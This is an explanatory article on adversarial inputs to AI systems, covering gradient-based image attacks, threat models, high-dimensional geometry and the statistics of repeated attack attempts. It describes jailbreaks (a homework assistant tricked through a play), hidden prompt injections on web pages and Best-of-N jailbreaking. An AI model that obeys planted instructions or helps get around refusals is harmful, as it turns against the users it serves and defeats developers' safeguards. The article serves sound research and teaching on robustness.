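# Adversarial inputs and the reliability of deployed AI systems

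## What is an adversarial input, and how does it differ from an ordinary error?

An adversarial input is one that somebody has built or selected to make an AI system fail. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network of the time, labelled a photograph of a panda as a panda with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then raised or lowered each pixel value very slightly, and GoogLeNet labelled the new picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, although a person sees no difference between the two pictures.

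The step was 0.007 on the network's numerical scale, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image file. The direction of each step mattered. Training a network means reducing its loss, a number that is high when the network's answer is wrong. For every pixel value, the researchers calculated whether a small increase or decrease would raise the loss, and moved the value that way. In symbols, the change is η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), where x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters, J the loss and ε the size of the step. Standard software for training networks already computes the gradient ∇ₓJ, so the attack takes little computation.

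The panda image is a weak attack in practice. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) notes that a small rotation or rescaling usually restores the earlier label. Other adversarial images are more robust. OpenAI describes some that still fooled a classifier after being printed on plain paper and photographed with a smartphone. In one, the classifier labeled a washer as a safe.

### Error rates and error sets

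Every classifier makes mistakes. Developers normally measure how often by running the classifier on inputs meant to resemble ordinary use and recording the failures. The source from which they randomly draw these inputs is the test distribution, and the share on which the classifier fails is its error rate. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) states the usual assumption that all training and test inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution. If later inputs also come from that distribution, the error rate is a good forecast of how often the classifier will fail.

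A system's error set contains all the inputs on which it fails, whether or not they ever turn up in testing. The error rate measures only how much of the test distribution falls inside this set. It doesn't show where the set lies, what its members look like, or how close they are to inputs that the system handles correctly. For example, suppose two programs that read handwritten digits each have an error rate of 1%. One fails on smudged digits, so its owner can have a clerk check anything smudged. The other fails on clean digits with no apparent pattern, so its owner can't tell which ones the clerk should check.

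The second program's mistakes are unpredictable failures, meaning that nobody could have described their triggers in advance, even if everybody knows the overall rate. Other failures are predictable. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that cannot recognise a fish because it has never encountered one. Any developer could foresee that. But CSET adds that people cannot always intuit which inputs will look unfamiliar to a model. Goodfellow once photographed an apple in a mesh bag, and a state-of-the-art vision model returned a single tag, "material". His family could at least tell that it was fruit, with apple as their top guess. A developer would probably not have listed mesh bags as a known weakness beforehand.

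An error rate reveals little about which inputs a model gets wrong, and this is easiest to see on small models. In 2014, Goodfellow and his colleagues trained a logistic regression, with one weight per pixel, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It erred on 1.6% of ordinary test digits. When they shifted each pixel by a quarter of the range from blank to full ink, in the direction determined by the weights, it erred on 99%. These changes are visible, unlike those to the panda image, but people still read the digits without difficulty. Anyone could have printed out all the model's weights beforehand, but to a human eye the pattern in them did not look related to 3s and 7s.

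In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that random noise did far less damage than adversarial changes of about the same size. Their network misclassified about 2% of ordinary test digits. For every test digit, they searched for the smallest change that would cause an error and always found one, so the error rate on the altered digits was 100%. Comparable random noise produced an error rate of 2.2%. In a related test, they added noise roughly sixteen times as strong, which made the digits almost illegible, but the classifier still got half of them right.

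### The average and the worst case

Bad handwriting, fog and dirty lenses cause errors in ordinary use, but they occur regardless of where a classifier is weak. An attacker searches for those weaknesses. Goodfellow describes two ways this breaks the assumption behind the error rate, which is that inputs are drawn independently from the test distribution. The attacker can send unusual inputs that the test distribution would almost never produce, or can find one input that the model gets wrong and send it repeatedly, so that the inputs are no longer independent. The second method works even if the attacker can choose only from ordinary test inputs.

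The difference fits into two short formulas. Let f be the system, x an input and y the correct output for it. The loss L(f(x), y) measures how bad the system's answer is; for plain counting, it is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Let D be the test distribution and S the set of inputs that the attacker is able to supply. Then

average-case loss = E[ L(f(x), y) ], for (x, y) ~ D

worst-case loss = max L(f(x), y), for x in S

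where E stands for the average over random draws. With the plain 0-or-1 loss the average is simply the error rate. The maximum is 1 if S contains even one member of the error set, and 0 if it contains none. A system that fails on one test input in a hundred and a system that fails on one in a million have average losses that differ by a factor of ten thousand. As long as the attacker can supply one of the failing inputs, their worst-case loss is identical, because probability does not appear in the second formula.

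The maximum overstates the danger in one respect, because it describes an attacker who always finds a failure if there is one. Real attackers have limited time and money, so the risk they pose lies between the two formulas, and is closer to the maximum when they are better at searching.

Most experiments on images use a mixture of the two:

E[ max L(f(x′), y) ], for (x, y) ~ D and x′ in S(x)

Here S(x) contains every input within some fixed distance of the ordinary input x. The researcher draws test inputs at random, then lets an attacker replace each one with the worst input in its S(x). The 99% figure for the altered 3s and 7s was measured this way, and for that model the worst case can be calculated exactly. Write the correct label as y = +1 or −1 and the model's score as w·x + b, where w holds the weights and b is a constant. The ordinary loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))), which is small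 when the score lies well on the correct side. An attacker who may shift every pixel by at most ε does the most harm by shifting each one by the full ε, in whichever direction moves the score towards the wrong side given the sign of that pixel's weight. Together these shifts move the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The worst-case loss is therefore log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))). A picture has hundreds of pixels or more, so ε‖w‖₁ can be large even when ε is small.

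Deep networks have no such neat solution. Researchers run a search and report the worst input it finds, but a better search might find a worse one. Goodfellow therefore warns that accuracy figures under attack are usually upper bounds. Only a proof, known as certified robustness, can establish that no change within a stated limit will alter the system's output.

Goodfellow explains the distance limit in S(x) as a way to avoid labeling every attack image by hand. Researchers need the correct label to score a system on an altered image, and paying people to provide it is slow and expensive. If the change is small enough, they can reuse the original image's label. Someone attacking a real system doesn't have to keep changes small and can use any input that serves the purpose. Goodfellow therefore regards the contest with a distance limit as a toy game that is mostly irrelevant to practical security,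 but valuable for basic research because it is clear and has proved so hard for defenders to win.

### Threat models

Neither formula for the worst case is meaningful until S is specified. A threat model specifies it by stating what attackers want, know and can change, and what resources they have. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history and survey of the field, organises its threat model around the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability.

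An attacker who needs one specific error faces a harder task than one who is content with any error. Goodfellow gives the example of a building with a face-recognition lock, where an intruder gets in only if the system misidentifies him as someone with access.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's internals, as in the panda case, where the researchers needed the network's gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Authors use "black box" loosely, and Biggio and Roli argue that no attacker starts from complete ignorance. Anybody who attacks an image classifier knows that it takes pixels as input and roughly what it is supposed to recognise. Attackers need some knowledge of this kind, because adding dormant code to a malicious program achieves nothing if the detector classifies programs only by what they do when they run.

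Keeping a model secret offers limited protection. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013, describes attacks on detectors of malicious PDF files. The detectors counted certain keywords in a file's structure. Adding material to a PDF is easy, but removing it tends to corrupt the file, so the threat model allowed only additions. The attack searched for the file x that minimised the detector's suspicion score g(x), subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max, where x₀ is the original malicious file and d counts the added keywords. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector could get past a linear classifier almost every time with five to ten additions. An attacker without this knowledge collected 100 files, a fifth as many as the detector had trained on, labelled them by querying the detector, and trained a substitute to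 attack instead. The success rate fell only slightly. Neural networks were more resistant to the plain version of the search, which tended to stall on them, until the researchers also steered it towards files resembling legitimate ones.

The substitute works because an attack made for one model can also succeed against another, which is called transfer. Usually only some attacks transfer. When Szegedy and colleagues gave their altered digits to a second network, trained on entirely different examples, it misclassified only 5.9% of them. When they made the changes somewhat more than half again as large, it misclassified 43%.

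The outcome also depends on who moves first. If the attacker does, the defender can train on the attack and, in Goodfellow's judgement, usually wins. If the defender has to commit to a defence first, the attacker can study it and design an attack specifically against it, which is called an adaptive attack. Goodfellow gives this as the main reason the problem remains unsolved.

Researchers then report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that reach their goal. They should also report how many attempts the attacker was allowed, because an attacker is more likely to succeed in a thousand tries than in one.

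### Examples, jailbreaks and injections

The meaning of "adversarial example" has changed. Goodfellow, who coined the term, now applies it to any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it works. He counts his apple in the mesh bag because he deliberately looked for a context that would fool the model. In the older, narrower usage, which is more convenient when discussing language models, an adversarial example is an adversarial input made by slightly changing an input that the system handles correctly. A handwritten 3 with a few altered grey values that a classifier reads as a 7 is an adversarial example in this sense, while the apple is another kind of adversarial input. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, provides a fuller official vocabulary.

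A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a school's homework assistant might refuse to give out finished answers, but a pupil could get one by asking for a short play in which a teacher reads the solution aloud. The pupil can type anything, so the attack isn't limited to small changes to an original input.

In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email. For example, a user asks an assistant to compare the lunch menus of five cafés, and one café's page contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for AI systems to recommend that café first. The user has done nothing unusual and is the victim of the attack, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Injection becomes more serious when the model is an agent, a language model that can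 act through tools, for example by browsing, sending email or running code, because the planted instruction may then lead to an action as well as a bad recommendation.

### Origins and boundaries

Biggio and Roli date the field from 2004 and call it a misconception, common in papers, that it began with work on deep networks around 2014. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, soon followed by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a linear filter while keeping it readable. Spammers misspelled words that filters associated with spam and added words typical of honest mail. In 2005 they began to put the message inside an image, and once filters could extract text from images, spammers added random visual noise, much like the noise in the puzzles websites used to keep spam programs out. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues extended the attack from linear classifiers to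 more complex ones, including neural networks, by using the classifier's gradient to choose the changes. Later that year Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small to see could make a deep network label many different pictures as ostriches, though it had recognised the originals correctly. It seems plausible, as Goodfellow argues, that interest grew then because machine-learning systems had until about 2013 made so many mistakes on ordinary inputs that hardly anyone cared about mistakes produced on purpose.

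The term "adversarial input" does not cover data poisoning or model theft, two related kinds of attack. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns the wrong behaviour, whereas an adversarial input reaches a finished model through the same channel as everyone else's inputs. In model theft, the attacker sends many queries and uses the answers to train a copy. The copy may later help in building adversarial inputs, as the substitute PDF detector did, but the theft itself does not require the system to make a mistake.

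## Why can a very accurate system still be close to failure on almost every input?

In the experiment by Szegedy and colleagues, errors on handwritten digits were rare in testing, yet every digit was close to an image that would be misclassified. The number of pixels in an image explains much of this. A picture with thousands of pixels is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where distance and volume behave quite differently than in three dimensions.

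### Small changes that add up

Suppose a linear classifier, like the one for 3s and 7s, answers "cat" if its weighted sum of 10,000 pixels is above zero. Each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker can raise or lower each pixel by 0.01, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. Changing one pixel by that amount moves the sum by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. But if the attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight and lowers the rest, the 10,000 changes together raise the sum by 1.0.

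If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, most of the effects on the score cancel. The sum of n independent steps of equal size is typically about √n times as large as one step, so the score moves by about 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01. Both altered pictures differ from the original by 0.01 at every pixel, but the chosen changes move the score 100 times as far. This ratio is the square root of the number of pixels, so it is 10 for a picture of 100 pixels and 1,000 for a picture of a million.

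Suppose a cat picture scores 0.5. The random changes almost never take the score outside the range from 0.46 to 0.54, so a developer could test noisy copies for years without seeing an error. An attacker needs to change each pixel by only a little over 0.005. The developer would need far larger random changes to see any errors. At 0.2 per pixel, about forty times the attacker's change, the score typically moves by 0.2, and about 0.6% of the noisy copies score below zero. So even a small error rate under heavy noise is a sign that the boundary is near.

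### From errors in noise to errors nearby

The same reasoning gives an exact distance for any classifier with a flat boundary. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the formula

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

The formula describes a clean picture that the classifier gets right and many noisy copies of it, each made by adding to every pixel value an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong is μ, and d is the distance from the clean picture to the nearest error, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 because 1% of draws fall more than 2.33 standard deviations below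 the mean. The minus sign in the formula makes the distance positive.

Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can move a picture across it. That component is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions the picture has. If 1% of the noisy copies end up on the wrong side, the boundary must be 2.33σ away.

Ford and colleagues work this out for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values, so n is 3,072. With σ = 0.1, the typical size of the noise is σ√n, or 5.54. If a linear classifier errs on 1% of these noisy copies, it must have an error at distance 0.23 from the original photograph, more than twenty times closer than a typical noisy copy. If the input had only three values, noise with the same σ would have a typical size of about 0.17, and the nearest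 error would be further away than most of the noisy copies. The formula for d does not include n, so adding dimensions increases the size of the noise without changing the distance to the boundary.

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so it was unclear whether the formula would apply to them. For each test picture, the researchers found the σ at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used the network's gradient to search for the nearest error. They did this on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a large collection of full-size photographs. Some networks were trained normally, some were trained on noisy pictures, and one was trained adversarially, meaning that the developer attacked it during training and taught it the right answers. For most pictures, the nearest error found was close to the predicted distance. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further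 away than predicted. The search may have missed nearer errors.

When noise at σ = 0.08 was added to copies of a panda photograph, a network labelled 0.1% of them "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. When the researchers accepted any wrong label, they found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. The flat-boundary picture does not hold for every network, since adversarial training made one network for handwritten digits more resistant to small changes without reducing its errors in noise.

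The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality removes the assumption of a flat boundary. The noisy copies form a cloud around the clean picture. Of all the regions that contain, say, 1% of the cloud, the one farthest from a typical point of the cloud is everything on one side of a flat boundary. So for any classifier that errs on a share μ of the noisy copies, with μ below one half, at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error.

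The theorem measures the distance from the noisy copies to the errors, but an attacker usually starts from a clean picture, which could in principle be further away. Ford and colleagues measured the median distance from the noisy copies for five networks and found it close to the maximum that the theorem allows. These networks did not have unusually twisted boundaries that better engineering could straighten out, so a developer would have to reduce the error rate in noise to put the errors much further from the noisy copies.

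Classifying noisy pictures accurately is difficult, even for a network trained on them. A CIFAR-10 network trained on noisy pictures (σ = 0.15) classified 99.9% of the noisy training pictures correctly but only 77.5% of the noisy test pictures. An ordinary network classifies about 95% of clean test pictures correctly. The high accuracy that developers report applies to the test distribution, and a small amount of noise is enough to move an input outside it.

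### Two spheres

Proofs about photographs are hard to get because nobody can write down the distribution that photographs come from. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, invented a task with a distribution they could write down. Each input is a list of 500 numbers, representing a point in 500-dimensional space that is exactly 1 or exactly 1.3 from the centre. The network has to classify which of these two spheres the point is on. A short program could do this without error by calculating the distance.

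The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points. It made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. They then searched for errors by starting from a random point and moving it step by step in the direction that raised the network's loss. After each step they put the point back on its sphere, so the correct answer never changed. The search found errors on the inner sphere at a mean distance of 0.18 from the starting points. For comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

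Every point on the sphere is a legitimate input and equally likely to come up. The network's errors here therefore cannot be explained by some researchers' suggestion that adversarial examples exist because an altered picture is no longer natural and the network has never learned to deal with it. The errors occupy very little of the sphere. In a random two-dimensional slice through the space, the network's boundary was almost ideal, but in a slice along two directions that the search had found, the network misclassified the entire outer circle. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors, although some may have existed.

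Gilmer and colleagues proved a limit on how far away the errors can be. If the error rate on the inner sphere is μ, the greatest possible average distance from a random point to the nearest error is approximately

Φ⁻¹(1−μ) / √n

whatever the network looks like inside. The arrangement that keeps errors furthest away is to collect them all in one round cap. On an ordinary globe, a cap around the North Pole with 1% of the surface reaches down to a latitude of about 79 degrees, and most of the world is a long way from it. In 500 dimensions nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, so a cap with 1% of the surface has to reach down to about 6 degrees. A typical point is then only a short step from the edge of the cap. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure: in many high-dimensional spaces, almost everything lies near any region that takes up half of the space.

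For n = 500, √n is 22.4. At an error rate of 1 in 100, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so the best possible average distance to the nearest error is about 0.10. At 1 in a million, Φ⁻¹(0.999999) is 4.75 and the distance is about 0.21. Making errors ten thousand times rarer therefore only about doubles the best possible distance. At 1 in 10 million the limit is only 0.23, which suggests that the network with errors at a distance of 0.18 was not especially badly built. With 50,000 dimensions, these distances would be ten times smaller.

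The researchers trained 60 networks, using three designs and five amounts of training data, and measured the error rate and the distance to the nearest error at several points during training. All three designs came close to the theoretical limit, even though one had eight layers and 29 million parameters and another had a single hidden layer. A few results seemed slightly better than the limit, probably because the search had not found the nearest error.

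### What the theorems leave open

The limit applies only if the error rate is above zero, and a network can reach zero on this task. One of the three designs squares its hidden values, and its boundary is an ellipsoid, a sphere stretched or squashed along 500 directions, with one coefficient for each direction. The network makes no errors if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. After the network was trained on an unlimited supply of fresh points, all its coefficients were in this range, so it had no adversarial examples.

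With one million training points, the same design again made no errors in 20 million random tests, but well over half of its coefficients were wrong. A random point has a little of its length in each of the 500 directions, so the coefficients that are too high and those that are too low average out, and the answer is right. If an attacker moves the point towards the directions whose coefficients are too high, the errors add up instead, as they do in the linear score over 10,000 pixels.

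More training did not necessarily help. Gilmer and colleagues started the network from a flawless solution and continued to train it. The average loss fell, but the worst-case loss rose quickly, and after 1,000 steps the network had adversarial examples again. The researchers also calculated that a simplified model of this kind with 2,000 inputs could ignore 62% of them and still have an error rate of around 1 in 10¹⁴. A model can therefore have a very low error rate without having learned the actual rule.

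Photographs and handwriting are a harder test for the theory because they are not spread evenly over a sphere. Gilmer and colleagues tested it on the standard collection of handwritten digits. They constructed a hypothetical error set that contained 1% of the digits and was an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Errors could be farther away because digits vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most others, so the errors could all lie at the far end of one of the directions of large variation, far from nearly all digits. On this data, the error rate alone does not force errors to be as close as they are, so defenders have room to improve.

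Another theorem, by Shafahi and colleagues, covers even classifiers that make no ordinary errors. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, set it out and test its assumptions. Think of every possible picture as a point in a cube with one dimension per pixel value. If a classifier assigns less than half of the cube to a class, then a picture of that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within distance ε, with a probability of at least

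1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the highest density that pictures of the class reach anywhere in the cube. If they were spread evenly over the whole cube, U would be 1, and practically every picture would have an adversarial example within a distance of 2. Two random points in the cube for CIFAR-10 are more than 22 apart.

Real pictures of one class fill only a tiny part of the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated this volume for seeds, dishes and AI-generated pictures, and found that it shrinks at least exponentially as the number of pixels grows. Their estimates are rough because they had to expand each class to at least 30,000 pictures with rotated, cropped and otherwise altered copies, but U is so large that no reasonable correction would matter. For vegetable seeds at 64 × 64 pixels, U exceeds e^22,000 and the guaranteed probability falls below zero, so the theorem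 guarantees nothing. The researchers also cite a proof by Pal and colleagues that a robust classifier can exist if each class is compact enough and far enough from the others.

Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, uses the data alone to derive lower limits on the error rate under attack, which also apply to classifiers with no ordinary errors. The argument pairs inputs of one class with inputs of another that are within the attacker's reach. To protect the first input in a pair, a classifier must give the same label to everything within reach of it, including the second input, which it then gets wrong. It therefore can't protect both. If a fifth of each of two equally common classes can be paired in this way, the error rate under attack will be at least 10% for any classifier.

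For ordinary photographs and tiny changes, this floor is presumably very low. People still recognise the panda after the attack, so the altered picture contains enough information to identify it. The difference must come from how networks use that information.

### Features that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks rely on patterns that predict the label but that people neither notice nor use. They define a feature f as any function that turns a picture x into a number. With labels y = +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average E[y · f(x)] is positive, so that its sign tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each picture, so a feature can be useful without being robust.

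The score over 10,000 pixels could be such a feature. If it is about 0.5 for cats and −0.5 for everything else, it predicts the label almost perfectly, but an attacker who can shift it by 1.0 can reverse it for every picture. Training that rewards only accuracy does not discourage the use of this score, because on ordinary pictures it predicts the label as well as a feature like "has pointed ears".

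In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each CIFAR-10 photograph until a standard network classified it as another class chosen at random, then relabelled it as that class. For example, a photograph of a dog that the network now classified as a cat was labelled "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network on these relabelled images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It classified 63.3% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained normally.

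A follow-up by Goh found that leaked visible information could explain a small part of the accuracy. A second version of the experiment addresses this by making the new label depend on the old one, so that all the dogs might become "cat" and all the cats "ship". A network that learned from visible shapes would then give systematically wrong answers on ordinary photographs. The network trained on these labels still classified 43.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, so the small changes must have contained patterns that are also present in real photographs of the new class.

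In the reverse experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training photographs so that they mainly contained features used by an adversarially trained network. A new network trained on these photographs in the ordinary way, without any attacks during training, was considerably harder to attack. So the vulnerability comes partly from the data.

This account also explains transfer. The geometry can explain why there is an error near every picture, but not why two separately trained networks should make the same error. If both have learned the same brittle pattern, an attack on that pattern works on both. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled photographs, the designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

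Brittle features are not a complete explanation, and Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that they are. They mention that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not use such features, and from which a new network can learn nothing useful. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), some brittle features are entangled with the visible ones and are less strange than they look. Judging by its title, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) rejects the account more firmly. Still, the relabelling results seem hard to explain if adversarial changes are just noise that happens to land in a gap. These results are also compatible with the geometry. The isoperimetric theorems limit how far away errors can be, and brittle features could be one reason networks for handwritten digits stay so far below the robustness the data would allow.

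### More pixels, smaller changes

If dimension matters, the same picture should be easier to attack at a higher resolution. Earlier studies usually compared different collections of images, so the subject changed along with the number of pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead reduced the same high-resolution pictures to four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400. They trained 192 networks, covering three collections, four designs and four approaches to defence, one of which was no defence. For each size, they took the network that was hardest to attack and measured how much change it took to fool it on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly.

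The mean squared change per pixel fell at every step up in picture size. From the smallest to the largest pictures, it fell by a factor of about 6 for photographs of food, 15 for vegetable seeds and more than 20 for AI-generated pictures, where the task was to identify the generator. Because the largest pictures have 39 times as many pixels as the smallest, the total distance to an error still rose, by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 2.7. But the higher resolution also increased the distance between any two pictures by a factor of about 6, so errors came closer relative to that distance.

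An attacker who wants one particular wrong label has to make moderately larger changes than one who will accept any wrong label. For the seeds, the mean squared change was on average 3.8 times as large at the lowest resolution and 2.3 times as large at the highest. For the AI-generated pictures, the ratio was no smaller at the highest resolution than at the lowest. The researchers prove that the difference should disappear in very high dimensions, but again only for classes spread out more evenly than real ones. They leave open whether the overall trend comes from the geometry, the way real pictures are distributed or the design of neural networks.

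Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study the inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, whether or not they resemble it. For each class in CIFAR-10, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network gave that class a probability above 90%. They repeated this many times and measured how many directions the resulting images varied in. For an ordinary network, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of one class varied in only 10 to 20, depending on the method. For CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, the images matched to a meaningless string of letters varied in as many directions as those matched to "a photo of a bedroom", and both sets looked like noise to a person.

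If the network's "cat" region extends in almost every direction, it probably passes close to every photograph of a dog. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks and found that those that resisted attacks better had regions with fewer dimensions. The most resistant network withstood attacks on about 70% of test pictures, but its regions still had around 250 dimensions. The images it produced for a few classes with the lowest-dimensional regions began to look like real horses and dogs.

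Part of this correlation may come from the method. Random noise already varies in all 3,072 directions, and the search stops as soon as the network is confident. If the "cat" region is close to every starting point, the search will barely change the noise, and the images will have a high measured dimension for that reason alone. The result is good evidence that such regions are close to everything, but weaker evidence that their dimension is the cause.

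### Text is different

All of these results use a measure of distance that adds up small changes to numbers. Words can't be changed by a hundredth the way pixel values can. A pupil who gets a finished answer out of a homework assistant by asking for a play has not made a small change to an earlier request, so there is no nearby original to measure from. The geometry alone therefore doesn't explain jailbreaks or prompt injections in natural language. It applies more directly to the images that some of these models also accept.

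Concentration theorems exist for strings of symbols, with distance counted as the number of symbols changed, but they need the symbols to be largely independent of one another, which the words in a sentence are not. Salvatore and colleagues expect something similar to their image result to hold for language models, though they leave this for later work. They suggest that for any given next word, there are probably exponentially many strings of gibberish after which the model would assign that word a high probability. Even if they are right, this would explain attacks that use gibberish better than attacks in fluent English.

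A weaker argument does carry over from images to text. There are far more possible texts than anyone could test, and training a model to reduce its average loss on ordinary texts doesn't determine what it does with many of the others. But we can't calculate from this how many errors there are or how hard they are to find. A model can also fail even when it reads the input correctly. If a café's web page contains a hidden instruction to recommend that café, the model may understand the sentence but mistakenly treat it as an instruction from the user.

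## How fast does repeated trying raise an attacker's chance of success?

An image classifier normally gives the same answer to the same picture. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a model may refuse a request nine times and comply the tenth time. An attacker can therefore succeed by repeating the same request, and a failure that is rare in testing can become likely over many attempts.

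### Independent attempts

Let p be the probability that a single attempt succeeds, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Attempts (k) | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
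| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63.2% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63.2% |

If an attacker makes k independent attempts, each with a small chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is roughly k times p as long as that product is well below 1, so doubling the attempts roughly doubles the chance. The chance reaches about 63% after 1/p attempts and about 95% after 3/p. If a developer makes success on each attempt ten times rarer, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts for the same overall chance.

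How much protection this gives depends on the time and effort each attempt takes. A person who spends ten minutes on each attempt would need about 1,700 hours, or most of a working year, to make 10,000 attempts. A program that makes one attempt per second would finish in under three hours. A prompt injection can take even less effort, because the attacker has to plant it only once and every agent that reads it is another attempt. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, points out that one instruction planted in a public web page can compromise any agent that processes the page.

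### Easy and hard targets

The formula holds for a single target, meaning one thing an attacker wants from a model, such as a forbidden answer or an unauthorised payment. Researchers usually test many targets and publish the average success rate. If the targets differ in difficulty, using this average as p gives the wrong result.

Suppose an attempt succeeds 10% of the time on one target and 0.1% of the time on a second, harder target. The average success rate is then 5.05%.

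| Attempts on each target | Easy target | Hard target | Average of the two | Formula with p = 5.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 5.05% | 5.05% |
| 10 | 65% | 1.0% | 33% | 40% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 9.5% | 55% | 99% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 82% | over 99.9% |

After 100 attempts, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded against the easy target, so any further rise in the average success rate has to come from the hard target, where progress is a hundred times slower. For independent attempts on targets of unequal difficulty, the formula with the average p always overstates the average success rate when k is above 1.

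To an attacker who doesn't know which of the two targets they are facing, the same effect will look like a run of bad luck. Their first attempt has a 5.05% chance of success. After ten failures, the target is probably the hard one, and the eleventh attempt has only a 2.7% chance.

Real collections contain many targets of many difficulties. In 2024 Hughes and colleagues attacked several well-known models with a method called Best-of-N jailbreaking. They found that the average attack success rate after k attempts, ASR(k), roughly followed a power law:

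−log ASR(k) ≈ a · k^(−b)

The constants a and b depended on the model and on whether the attack used text, images or audio. Once most targets have been broken, −log ASR(k) is almost equal to the share of targets not yet broken. For example, −log ASR(k) is 0.051 when that share is 5%. So the share shrank as a power of the number of attempts. This was puzzling, because the probability that any one target is still unbroken after k attempts is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law.

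*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) resolved the puzzle using the same data, which covered 159 requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful prompts. The decline was exponential for each individual request, as expected from the formula, and followed a power law only when averaged across requests.

A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose the success probabilities of the targets are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share that holds out after k attempts is then the average of (1 − p)^k over all values of p, which is

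∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1 / (k + 1)

After 99 attempts, 1% of the targets are still unbroken. If every target had the average success probability of 50% per attempt, that share would be below 1 in 10²⁹.

In general, only the hardest targets matter when k is large. After k attempts, most targets with a p well above 1/k have fallen and most with a p well below 1/k have not. The share still holding out therefore depends on how many targets have a p close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of targets near p = 0 is C · p^(b−1), then for large k

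−log ASR(k) ≈ C · Γ(b) · k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, a constant for any given b. They also prove the converse under mild conditions: a power law in the average implies a density of this form. If b is 1, ten times as many attempts reduce the share holding out to a tenth. If b is 0.3, they only halve it.

For one model in the data, Meta's small Llama 3 8B, the average success rate rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that every request succeeded against it within the permitted number of attempts, so no group of very hard requests slowed the rise. This is good support for their account, since the same theory explains the exception.

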